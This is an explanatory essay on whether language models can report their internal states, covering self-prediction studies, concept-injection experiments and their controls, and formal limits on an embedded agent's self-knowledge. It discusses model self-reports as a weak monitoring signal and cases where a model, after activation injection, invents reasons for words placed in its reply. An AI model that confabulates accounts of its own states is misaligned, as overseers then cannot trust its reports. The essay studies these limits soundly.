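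## Can a language model report its own internal states?

A scaffold's record of commands can show that a model invented a test result, but not what happened inside the network. If a model writes that it is unsure of an answer, or that it chose a rhyme before it began the line, the text alone doesn't show whether the statement describes the network's activity or just resembles what people write about themselves.

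A report of an internal state counts as introspection if it meets three conditions. It must be accurate. The state must have caused the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. And the information must not be available to an observer who sees only the model's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer. This report fails the second condition, because the model learned the description in training and would give it without examining anything. A report that repeats the number in a token-budget notice fails the third condition, because anyone who can see the conversation can read that number.

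### Two definitions and a thermometer

Researchers disagree about the third condition. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) leave it out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under their "lightweight" definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

Even this definition excludes many self-reports. For example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. The researchers concluded that the description imitated what human writers say about their work.

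Their second case was the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. The software applies this setting after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network can't read it directly. But the temperature affects the text, which goes back into the network. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly estimated that the setting was low, citing the consistency of its recent responses. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. The same prompt at a high temperature did not produce an accurate report.

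Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a system can correctly report an internal state, and the state can cause the report, without the system introspecting. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the reading. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and their temperature caused the answer, but they haven't introspected. By the same reasoning, Gemini wasn't introspecting when it judged its sampling temperature from its own text.

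Some definitions of introspection require privileged access, meaning a way of learning about oneself that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. A hungry person can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while other people have to rely on signs such as facial expressions. Song and colleagues define introspection as any process that gives an AI information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

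One study asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The sentence had to be factual, crazy or neither, and its subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). At every temperature, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second test, models judged sentences by other models as well as their own. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models, and did no better than chance on either.

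Because the definition depends on how much computation an outside method needs, a model could stop counting as introspective if someone invented a way to read its internal states with less computation, even though the model itself had not changed. Comparing the model with an observer who sees only its behaviour avoids this problem. It also keeps the main point of Song and colleagues' objection, because a report that anyone could have worked out from the text is no better than an outside evaluator's.

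### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its response if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then gave it the original prompt to check the prediction against its actual response.

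Without specific training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
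|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o did not catch up with more training examples, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o was not just recalling facts about itself from the earlier training. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about.

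That would also explain where self-prediction fails. Trained models could not beat the simple baseline at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response, perhaps because a network can work out one word internally before it answers, but not a whole story. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a user's hint or follow-up question would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

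*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for the positive results. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ in training and design, rather than because GPT-4o lacks access to Llama's internal states. A fairer comparison would replace GPT-4o with a model very similar to Llama.

Their own experiments did this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. They used pairs of sentences that were almost identical, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

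ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

ΔMeta = log P("1") − log P("2")

The first line compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences as text. The second compares the probabilities of the model's two possible answers when it is asked which sentence is better, averaged over both orders of presentation. If a model is eight times as likely to produce the first sentence as the second, ΔDirect is about 2.1. If a model can introspect on this preference, its answers should track its own ΔDirect more closely than the ΔDirect of a very similar model.

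The models' answers to grammar questions correlated only weakly with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher within a single model than between near-identical models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they must have understood the task. They seem to answer questions about grammar using knowledge that is partly separate from what they use to produce sentences.

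The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But the grammar study exposes a gap in the earlier one, which did not test whether a near-twin of Llama, trained on Llama's answers, could predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. If it could, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. Lindsey prefers to call such predictions self-modelling, because they concern how a model would behave in some situation and not what is happening inside it now.

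### Concept injection

To test a model's report of its current state, a researcher needs to know what that state is. Lindsey therefore created a state in the model and then asked the model about it.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adjusts the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some directions in the space correspond to concepts. Pushing the activations in the direction for bread makes the model more likely to write about bread.

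Lindsey's main experiment had five steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a vector v that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
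3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, replace its activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. On control trials, change nothing.
5. Count the trial as a success only if the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

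If a model had only three activations, (2, 0, 1), and the bread vector were (1, −1, 0), injecting that vector at strength 2 would change the activations to (4, −2, 1). The prompt would stay the same, so an observer reading it could not detect the injection.

The order required in the last step matters because the injection also affects what the model writes. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then said it had detected a thought. It could have inferred this from its own odd sentence, just as Gemini inferred its temperature.

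Lindsey tested 50 concepts on a range of Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. The model often failed to report weaker injections, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

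Detecting that a concept has been injected is better evidence of introspection than naming the concept, because an injected bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything unusual. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) calls this kind of shortcut "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without going through the state the report describes. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth criterion for introspection, which requires the model to represent the fact that it is in the state and not just translate the state into words. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

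The result also depended on telling the model about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model recognized the concept.

### Prefilled words and silent words

A second experiment tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to introspect. Some systems let users prefill a model's reply, which means writing part of it for the model. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the answer was an accident.

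He next injected the bread vector while Opus 4.1 was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then called the word an accident much less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the prefilled word, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with its earlier activations.

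This experiment is better evidence of a working internal sensor than the first, because the model uses the information to distinguish its own words from words that somebody else has put in its reply. It also shows how the sensor can fail, since the injection produces a false reading and the model accepts it.

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations on request. He told a model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations aligned with the direction representing aquariums. They aligned more closely when the model was told to think about aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about them had much the same effect. In Opus 4.1, the alignment had fallen to its normal level by the last layer, so it had little or no influence on the sentence.

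In this sense, an instruction can operate an internal actuator, but only imprecisely. The aquarium signal was usually above normal even when the model was told not to think about aquariums. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism, in which some parts of the network carry information about earlier words forward by default and the instruction marks one of those words as more important. This wouldn't require the model to know anything about its own state.

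### Does "yes" mean that the model detected something?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, they injected concepts into the model and measured how far its scores shifted from "no" towards "yes". Under the strongest injection at the first layer, the shift was 3.19 points when they asked about an injected thought and 3.22 when they asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

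Before these controls, the model appeared to detect the strongest injections with 97.3% accuracy, but that figure was adjusted for its initial 3.96-point preference for "no". A shift of 3.19 points toward "yes" would have left "no" ahead by 0.77 points, so on average the model would still have denied that anything had happened.

Hahami and colleagues then set tasks on which a general bias towards "yes" would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model could do both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers. Its activations therefore contained usable information about where the disturbance was, even though its yes-or-no answers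 were uninformative.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking their question. The only remaining trace was in the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which it uses to continue a text. The earlier text was fixed in advance, so the model couldn't find evidence of the injection by rereading it.

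When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the question without any background information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" became 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Results from the other prompts make it less clear that the model had the ability all along and only needed an explanation. When asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model did best if meaningless filler text came before the question. Its accuracy was then 84% (the average of the rates for trials with and without an injection), compared with about 70% for the explanatory prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than chance.

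The control results were also less clear-cut than in Lindsey's experiment. Answers to simple factual questions barely shifted, but answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the questions about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that injections alter answers the model is unsure of.

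### What happens inside the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how detection works in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Some features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Other features in earlier layers respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of gates.

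A single direction that pushes Gemma towards "yes" can't fully explain how it detects injected concepts. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected both the difference between their vectors and the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led Gemma to report a thought, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction.

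Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought about as often without an injection as with one. To find out when in training the ability appears, the researchers tested another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each training stage. Training on examples of good responses did not reduce false alarms. They fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

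Training also seems to suppress true reports. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests sharply increased detection but caused some false alarms.

| Model and condition | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer and strength | About 20%, counting only replies that also name the concept | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, bare question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
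| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the injection and scoring methods differed. But within Qwen and Gemma, altering the prompt or one direction in the activations changed the rate more than one would expect if it measured a fixed ability.

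Researchers also dispute what the network detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) extended Lindsey's test with trials that changed the model's input instead of its activations. It found no evidence that models' reports track interventions on their hidden states in particular. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the objection that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input, so they may be detecting only that something is abnormal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results fit this objection, since Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model.

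Similarly, the vacuum robot could not tell a dead wheel motor from a slippery floor. An anomaly detector inside a network still counts as an internal sensor, because its reading can be wrong and an answer depends on it. But when a model says that somebody has injected a thought, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the model's activations don't fit the context, and the words "injected thought" come from the prompt.

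*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later tested the causal link more directly, keeping the text the same and varying the position of the injection. The researchers intervened on parts of the network and found components that influence whether the model reports an injection and which position it names. A report of position is harder to explain as a general sense of abnormality.

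### Which states can a model put into words?

Models report some concepts much more reliably than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With one prompt, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. These figures come from a layer near the end of the network, not from the answers the model would have given.

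Gemma's results suggest that a model may detect some concepts more often because they are easier to express in words. Of 500 concepts, Gemma detected 242 on at least 32% of trials and the other 258 less often. The researchers found the direction in its activations that best separated the averages of the two groups. Concepts further along this direction tended to be easier for the model to express in words, with a correlation of 0.605. Words such as "facts" and "knowledge" were at one end of the direction, and "confused" and "ambiguous" were at the other. This suggests that the states a model can report are not a random sample of its states, although the correlation doesn't show that being easy to express makes a concept easy to detect.

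Experiments modelled on neurofeedback, in which people learn to control a measurement of their own brain activity, provide similar evidence. Hahami and colleagues cite work in which Ji-An and colleagues gave models examples labelled according to the models' own activations. The models learned to report their activations along some directions better than others, depending on how interpretable the direction was and how much of the variation in activations it explained.

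A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected a model with a representation of pain, which need not involve any experience of pain. The representation changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. But none of their methods of questioning produced more reports of pain than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Asking while the representation was present made no difference.

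The researchers trained the model to name the pain state without error, so the information was available, but the model's ordinary answers did not use it. Similarly, in Qwen, the signal for "yes" after an injection approached 100% a few layers before the end of the network, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When such a model answers "no", the answer may reflect how it has learned to talk about itself rather than what its activations contain.

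*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes that training can improve how well models detect and locate injected concepts, but that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state. This makes the reports harder to interpret. For example, if every injection used in training also made the activations unusually large, a model could score perfectly by detecting only their size, and then miss an unwanted state that left their size unchanged. To rule this out, researchers have to test the model on states produced in a different way.

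### What the reports are good for now

At present detection rates, a "no" is very weak evidence that no concept was injected. Suppose a model detects 20% of injected concepts and never gives a false alarm. If half the trials contain an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

Repeating the question helps less than it would if the misses were independent, because a model that misses a concept once will probably miss it again. With independent misses, five questions would detect an injection 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected at strengths that were sufficient for others, and over half of the concepts in the Gemma study fell below its 32% threshold.

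A "yes" is more informative, but how much it tells us depends on how common the state is. A model that gives false alarms 1% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of giving none in 100 control trials, so Lindsey's results don't rule out that rate. If one conversation in a thousand contained an abnormal state, and the model detected 20% of them with that false-alarm rate, only about 2% of its positive reports would be correct. That is still about 20 times the rate among all conversations, so the reports may be useful for deciding which conversations to examine first, but a single report would not justify stopping a system.

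People can often get the same information in a better way than by asking the model. Binder and colleagues concede that the self-predictions they studied have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. A linguist who wants to know which sentence a model assigns a higher probability can compute the probabilities if the model is open. A developer with access to the activations can look for a particular concept directly, before the final layers, where Qwen's signal faded.

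But a direct search finds only the concepts someone decides to look for, whereas a model asked an open question can name anything it has words for. Its reports could therefore suggest what to search for, but someone would still need to check the activations, because even a successful report contains unverified claims. When Lindsey injected the vector for dust, Opus 4.1 named dust and added that the idea felt "artificially prominent". The concept it named matched the injected vector, but Lindsey had no measurement to compare with the claim about prominence.

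## How much of itself can an agent know?

Better training may make language models' reports about themselves more accurate, but some limits on self-knowledge apply to every machine, because a machine has to examine itself with a part of itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about, smaller than that environment and made of the same material.

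"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only with a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She can't store a detailed model of that world, and her own choice of action is one of the facts about it.

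Much of the theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter (2000) introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can produce. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward across them, assuming it will also choose the best actions later.

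An environment program q fits AIXI's experience if

U(q, a₁ … aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ

Here U is a general-purpose computer, the a's are AIXI's actions, and the o's and r's are the observations and rewards that follow. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

The actions are inputs to q, so none of these programs describes the machine that chose them. If AIXI controlled the vacuum robot, it could learn that driving towards the stairs is followed by low rewards. But none of its hypotheses would include a fall destroying the computer that runs AIXI. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no computer in its environment could run it exactly.

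*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) presents AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should approximate. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI has to be much bigger than the environment it learns about, not that it is impractical, since a theory can be useful without anyone running it. An embedded agent can't be that big, so it faces problems that a better approximation of AIXI would not solve.

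### Eight readings for 1,024 states

Demski and Garrabrant summarise one of these problems as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." For example, a machine with ten bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If three of those bits are a monitor meant to show the machine's state, the monitor has only eight possible readings, and each is compatible with 128 states, one for every setting of the other seven bits.

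The monitor can do better if the machine keeps it up to date. If its three bits always match three of the other seven, a reading leaves only four bits unknown, or 16 possible states. A five-bit monitor that always copied the other five bits would identify the state exactly, but only because the copying rules out all but 32 of the 1,024 states. If a fault stopped the copying, the states it had ruled out would become possible again, and the monitor's reading could not reveal that the copy was wrong.

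Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

The proof can be sketched with two assumptions. One is that the observer is only a part of the system, so at least two states of the whole system, s and s′, leave the observer in the same state:

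R(s) = R(s′), although s ≠ s′

Here R(s) is the observer's own state when the whole system is in state s. The other assumption is that the observer's conclusions depend only on its own state. Since R(s) and R(s′) are the same, the observer reaches the same conclusions in both cases and can't distinguish s from s′. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that such pairs must exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

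Better sensors don't remove this limit, because it is a limit on how much the observer can store. A second monitor could cover more of the machine, but its own bits would then need monitoring, which leads back to the regress of monitors. A separate computer with enough memory could record all ten bits of the example machine, because it would not be part of that machine.

The limit also applies to what an agent can know about its present state. The three-bit monitor could read the other seven bits in three rounds, but it would need somewhere to store the earlier readings, and the bits it read first might have changed by the time it finished.

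A commenter on the online version of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle represent the whole perfectly. Another reader replied that this requires infinite sets. The miniature has as many points as the full fractal only because both have infinitely many, but a real computer has finite memory.

### What a smaller self-model can still get right

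Breuer's theorem means that a self-model must treat some different states as the same, but it doesn't determine which ones. The vacuum robot has four actions, so a fixed rule that assigns one action to each of 1,024 states sorts them into at most four groups. Two bits are enough to identify the group, so a three-bit monitor has more possible readings than necessary.

A self-model is accurate enough for a task if the states it treats as the same call for the same actions, both now and later. For example, it can treat battery charges of 80% and 81% as the same, but not 80% and 3%. It must also distinguish a leaking battery at 80% from a healthy one at 80%, because they call for the same action now but different actions in an hour.

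The right grouping also depends on the task. A model that records only whether the robot can reach its charger is good enough for cleaning, but not for deciding when to replace the battery. A designer or a learning process must work out which differences matter. If the designer leaves out the condition of the dust sensor, the robot may stop cleaning when the sensor sticks, even if its model of everything else is very accurate.

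### A program that contains its own code

It might seem that a program can't contain its own complete text either, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that it can. For any computable procedure g that takes a program and an input, there is a program e such that

e(x) = g(e, x) for every input x

A programmer can therefore use "get my own source code" as a step in any program. One way to build such a program is to write it in two parts, A and B:

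1. Part A stores the text of part B.
2. Part B reads the stored text and works out what instruction would have stored it. That instruction is part A.
3. Part B joins the text of A to the stored text of B. It now has the whole program and can print it, measure it or pass it to g.

The copies don't nest forever because the program stores only B and reconstructs A. If B is 1,000 characters long, the whole program needs only a little over 2,000. Programmers call this technique quining, and Demski and Garrabrant use it in an example where an agent and its universe refer to each other's code.

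A program that can print its own source code doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem, because the code stays the same while the program's state changes. The code doesn't include the current contents of the program's memory or the charge in its battery. The stored copy of the code isn't an internal sensor either, because if a fault altered the running copy of an instruction, the program could still print the original. Gödel Agent's code-reading function is closer to a sensor because it inspects the running program.

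Even an agent that has its own code may not know what that code will do. A robot with a full listing of its route planner still has to run the planner, or do equivalent work, to find the route. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. An agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them.

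### The forecast that cannot come true

Suppose the vacuum robot has a forecaster that predicts whether it will go Left or Right next. The robot reads the forecast and does the opposite. A correct forecast F would have to satisfy F = not-F, which is impossible however powerful the forecaster is.

This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) traces its use in physics back to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, no map of an unfinished road can be accurate if the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route.

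The argument rules out a forecaster that always gives a definite answer, reveals it before the agent acts, and is right about every possible agent, including one that does the opposite of what it reads. Removing any of these conditions blocks the argument:

- If the robot doesn't see the forecast, the forecaster may be right every time. An engineer could run an exact copy of the robot's program on the same inputs and put the result in a sealed envelope.
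- If the robot ignores the forecast, the forecaster can also be right. If the robot obeys it, either forecast will come true.
- If the forecaster can give a probability, some contrary robots become predictable. Suppose that after reading a probability p of going Left, a robot goes Left with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50% is then correct.

A probability doesn't always help. A robot that goes Right whenever p is at least 50%, and Left otherwise, defeats every forecast it reads.

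The diagonal argument therefore sets no general limit on how often an agent can predict itself correctly. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly about half the time, but a much higher score would also have been consistent with the argument.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves related limits on prediction that don't depend on the precise laws of physics. He concludes that, even in a classical universe without chaos, Laplace was in a limited sense wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

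Diagonal arguments can also limit what an observer learns about its present state. Aerts's *Undecidable classical properties of observers* requires that an observer that can test for a property can also test for its opposite by swapping "yes" and "no". Without a requirement like this, a dust sensor stuck on Clean would count as a perfect observer of clean squares. Aerts proves that an observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it can't observe perfectly, so it can't perfectly observe its own state.

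### When an agent knows its choice too soon

A correct self-prediction can also interfere with a decision. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it already knows that it will take the $10. To compare its options, it asks what would probably happen if it took the $5:

P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

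The result is undefined, because the agent has given taking the $5 a probability of zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for proofs about how much money each action would bring, and takes the $10 if it finds none. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true when its first part is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true whenever the agent takes the $5. If the agent proves this statement and also proves that taking the $5 brings $5, it takes the $5, which makes both statements true.

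The agent will find such a proof if it searches for long enough. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. Here P is the claim that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings $0. Searching longer therefore leads the agent to take the $5, which is the wrong choice.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose its action at random, so that no action has a probability of zero. An agent that faces the problem many times can then observe what each bill is worth. But not every source of uncertainty works. Suppose a robot always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It may expect turning right to go badly simply because it would turn right only when damaged.

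### Does a good regulator need a model of itself?

These limits would be more troubling if an agent needed a complete self-model to control itself. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) is often cited as proof that control requires a model. In their set-up, a regulator picks a response r to the system's state s, and together these determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

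H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator picks its response by a fixed rule r = h(s), and they called this rule a model of the system.

Suppose the robot's processor can be under a light, medium or heavy load, and its fan has three speeds. Matching the speed to the load keeps the chip at 60 °C. A regulator that sometimes picked a speed leading to 70 °C would make the temperature less predictable. If two speeds both led to 60 °C under the same load, the regulator could use just one and still keep the chip at 60 °C. The simplest optimal regulator therefore uses one speed for each load, and this three-line rule is its "model".

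The proof is sound, but the title promises more than it delivers, for several reasons:

- Any fixed rule counts as a model. If running the fan at full speed kept the chip at 60 °C under every load, the simplest optimal regulator would always choose full speed, and its "model" would contain no information about the load.
- The regulator responds directly to the system's state, so it has nothing to infer or remember. The theorem doesn't require it to represent the system internally.
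- Low entropy isn't the same as a good result. A regulator that held the chip at a steady 120 °C and ruined it would score better than one that let it vary between 59 °C and 61 °C.
- The result covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. A thermostat that works well enough need not be optimal at all.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator does need something closer to a model. The regulator must store information from its observations before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows optimal choices must contain the probabilities of the system's states given those observations. A regulator that knows its one task in advance needs to store only what that task requires.

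Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore doesn't show that a self-regulating agent needs a self-model in any strong sense. A robot can regulate its charge with a single rule that sends it to its charger whenever the gauge falls below 20%. The theorem is also compatible with Breuer's, because h can assign the same response to many states.

A self-model becomes more useful when an agent has to predict the effects of responses it hasn't tried. Bongard's damaged robot used one to find a new gait. But the robot that ran T-Resilience recovered with an out-of-date self-model, so even for such predictions the model didn't have to be complete or fully accurate.

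### Putting the agent into its own model

Theorists have also tried to make the hypotheses of idealised agents like AIXI include the agents themselves. The need is clearest when two such agents share an environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains another AIXI is uncomputable, so neither agent's hypotheses include the true environment. An agent is said to have a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. Letting each agent run the other's program wouldn't help, because agent A would simulate agent B simulating A, and neither would finish.

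*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle's answer must be correct unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case the answer may be random.

The contrary robot shows how this avoids a contradiction. Suppose it asks the oracle whether it will go Left with a probability above 50%, then goes Right if the answer is yes and Left if it is no. If the probability of going Left were above 50%, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the robot would never go Left. If it were below 50%, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the robot would always go Left. The probability must therefore be exactly 50%, which means the oracle answers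 yes or no at random with equal probability. The game-theoretic solution to rock-paper-scissors is similar, with each player choosing each move at random a third of the time.

Reflective oracles let an agent treat other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that these agents still need unlimited processing power and that they know every consequence of their beliefs, which no embedded agent does.

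Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, models its own behaviour as well as its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as predicting its own future actions instead of searching through all possible plans. A planner that looks ten steps ahead, with four possible actions at each step, has to compare 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million. Self-AIXI compares only the four possible next actions, using its self-model to predict what it will do after each. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

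A wrong self-model can therefore lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the robot earns 7 points for staying in the hall. If it goes to the kitchen, it earns 10 points for cleaning and none for sitting idle. If its self-model gives a 60% chance that it will clean, it expects only 6 points from the kitchen, so it stays in the hall. It would have cleaned the kitchen, because cleaning earns more than sitting idle, but it never goes there and so doesn't learn this.

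Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that their proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and proposes having the agent take a random action with a small probability τ. With four actions and τ = 0.04, every action has at least a 1% chance at each step. The robot would then sometimes go to the kitchen and clean it, and its self-model could learn from the result. With this change, the paper proves, without the earlier assumptions, that the agent eventually comes close to optimal behaviour.

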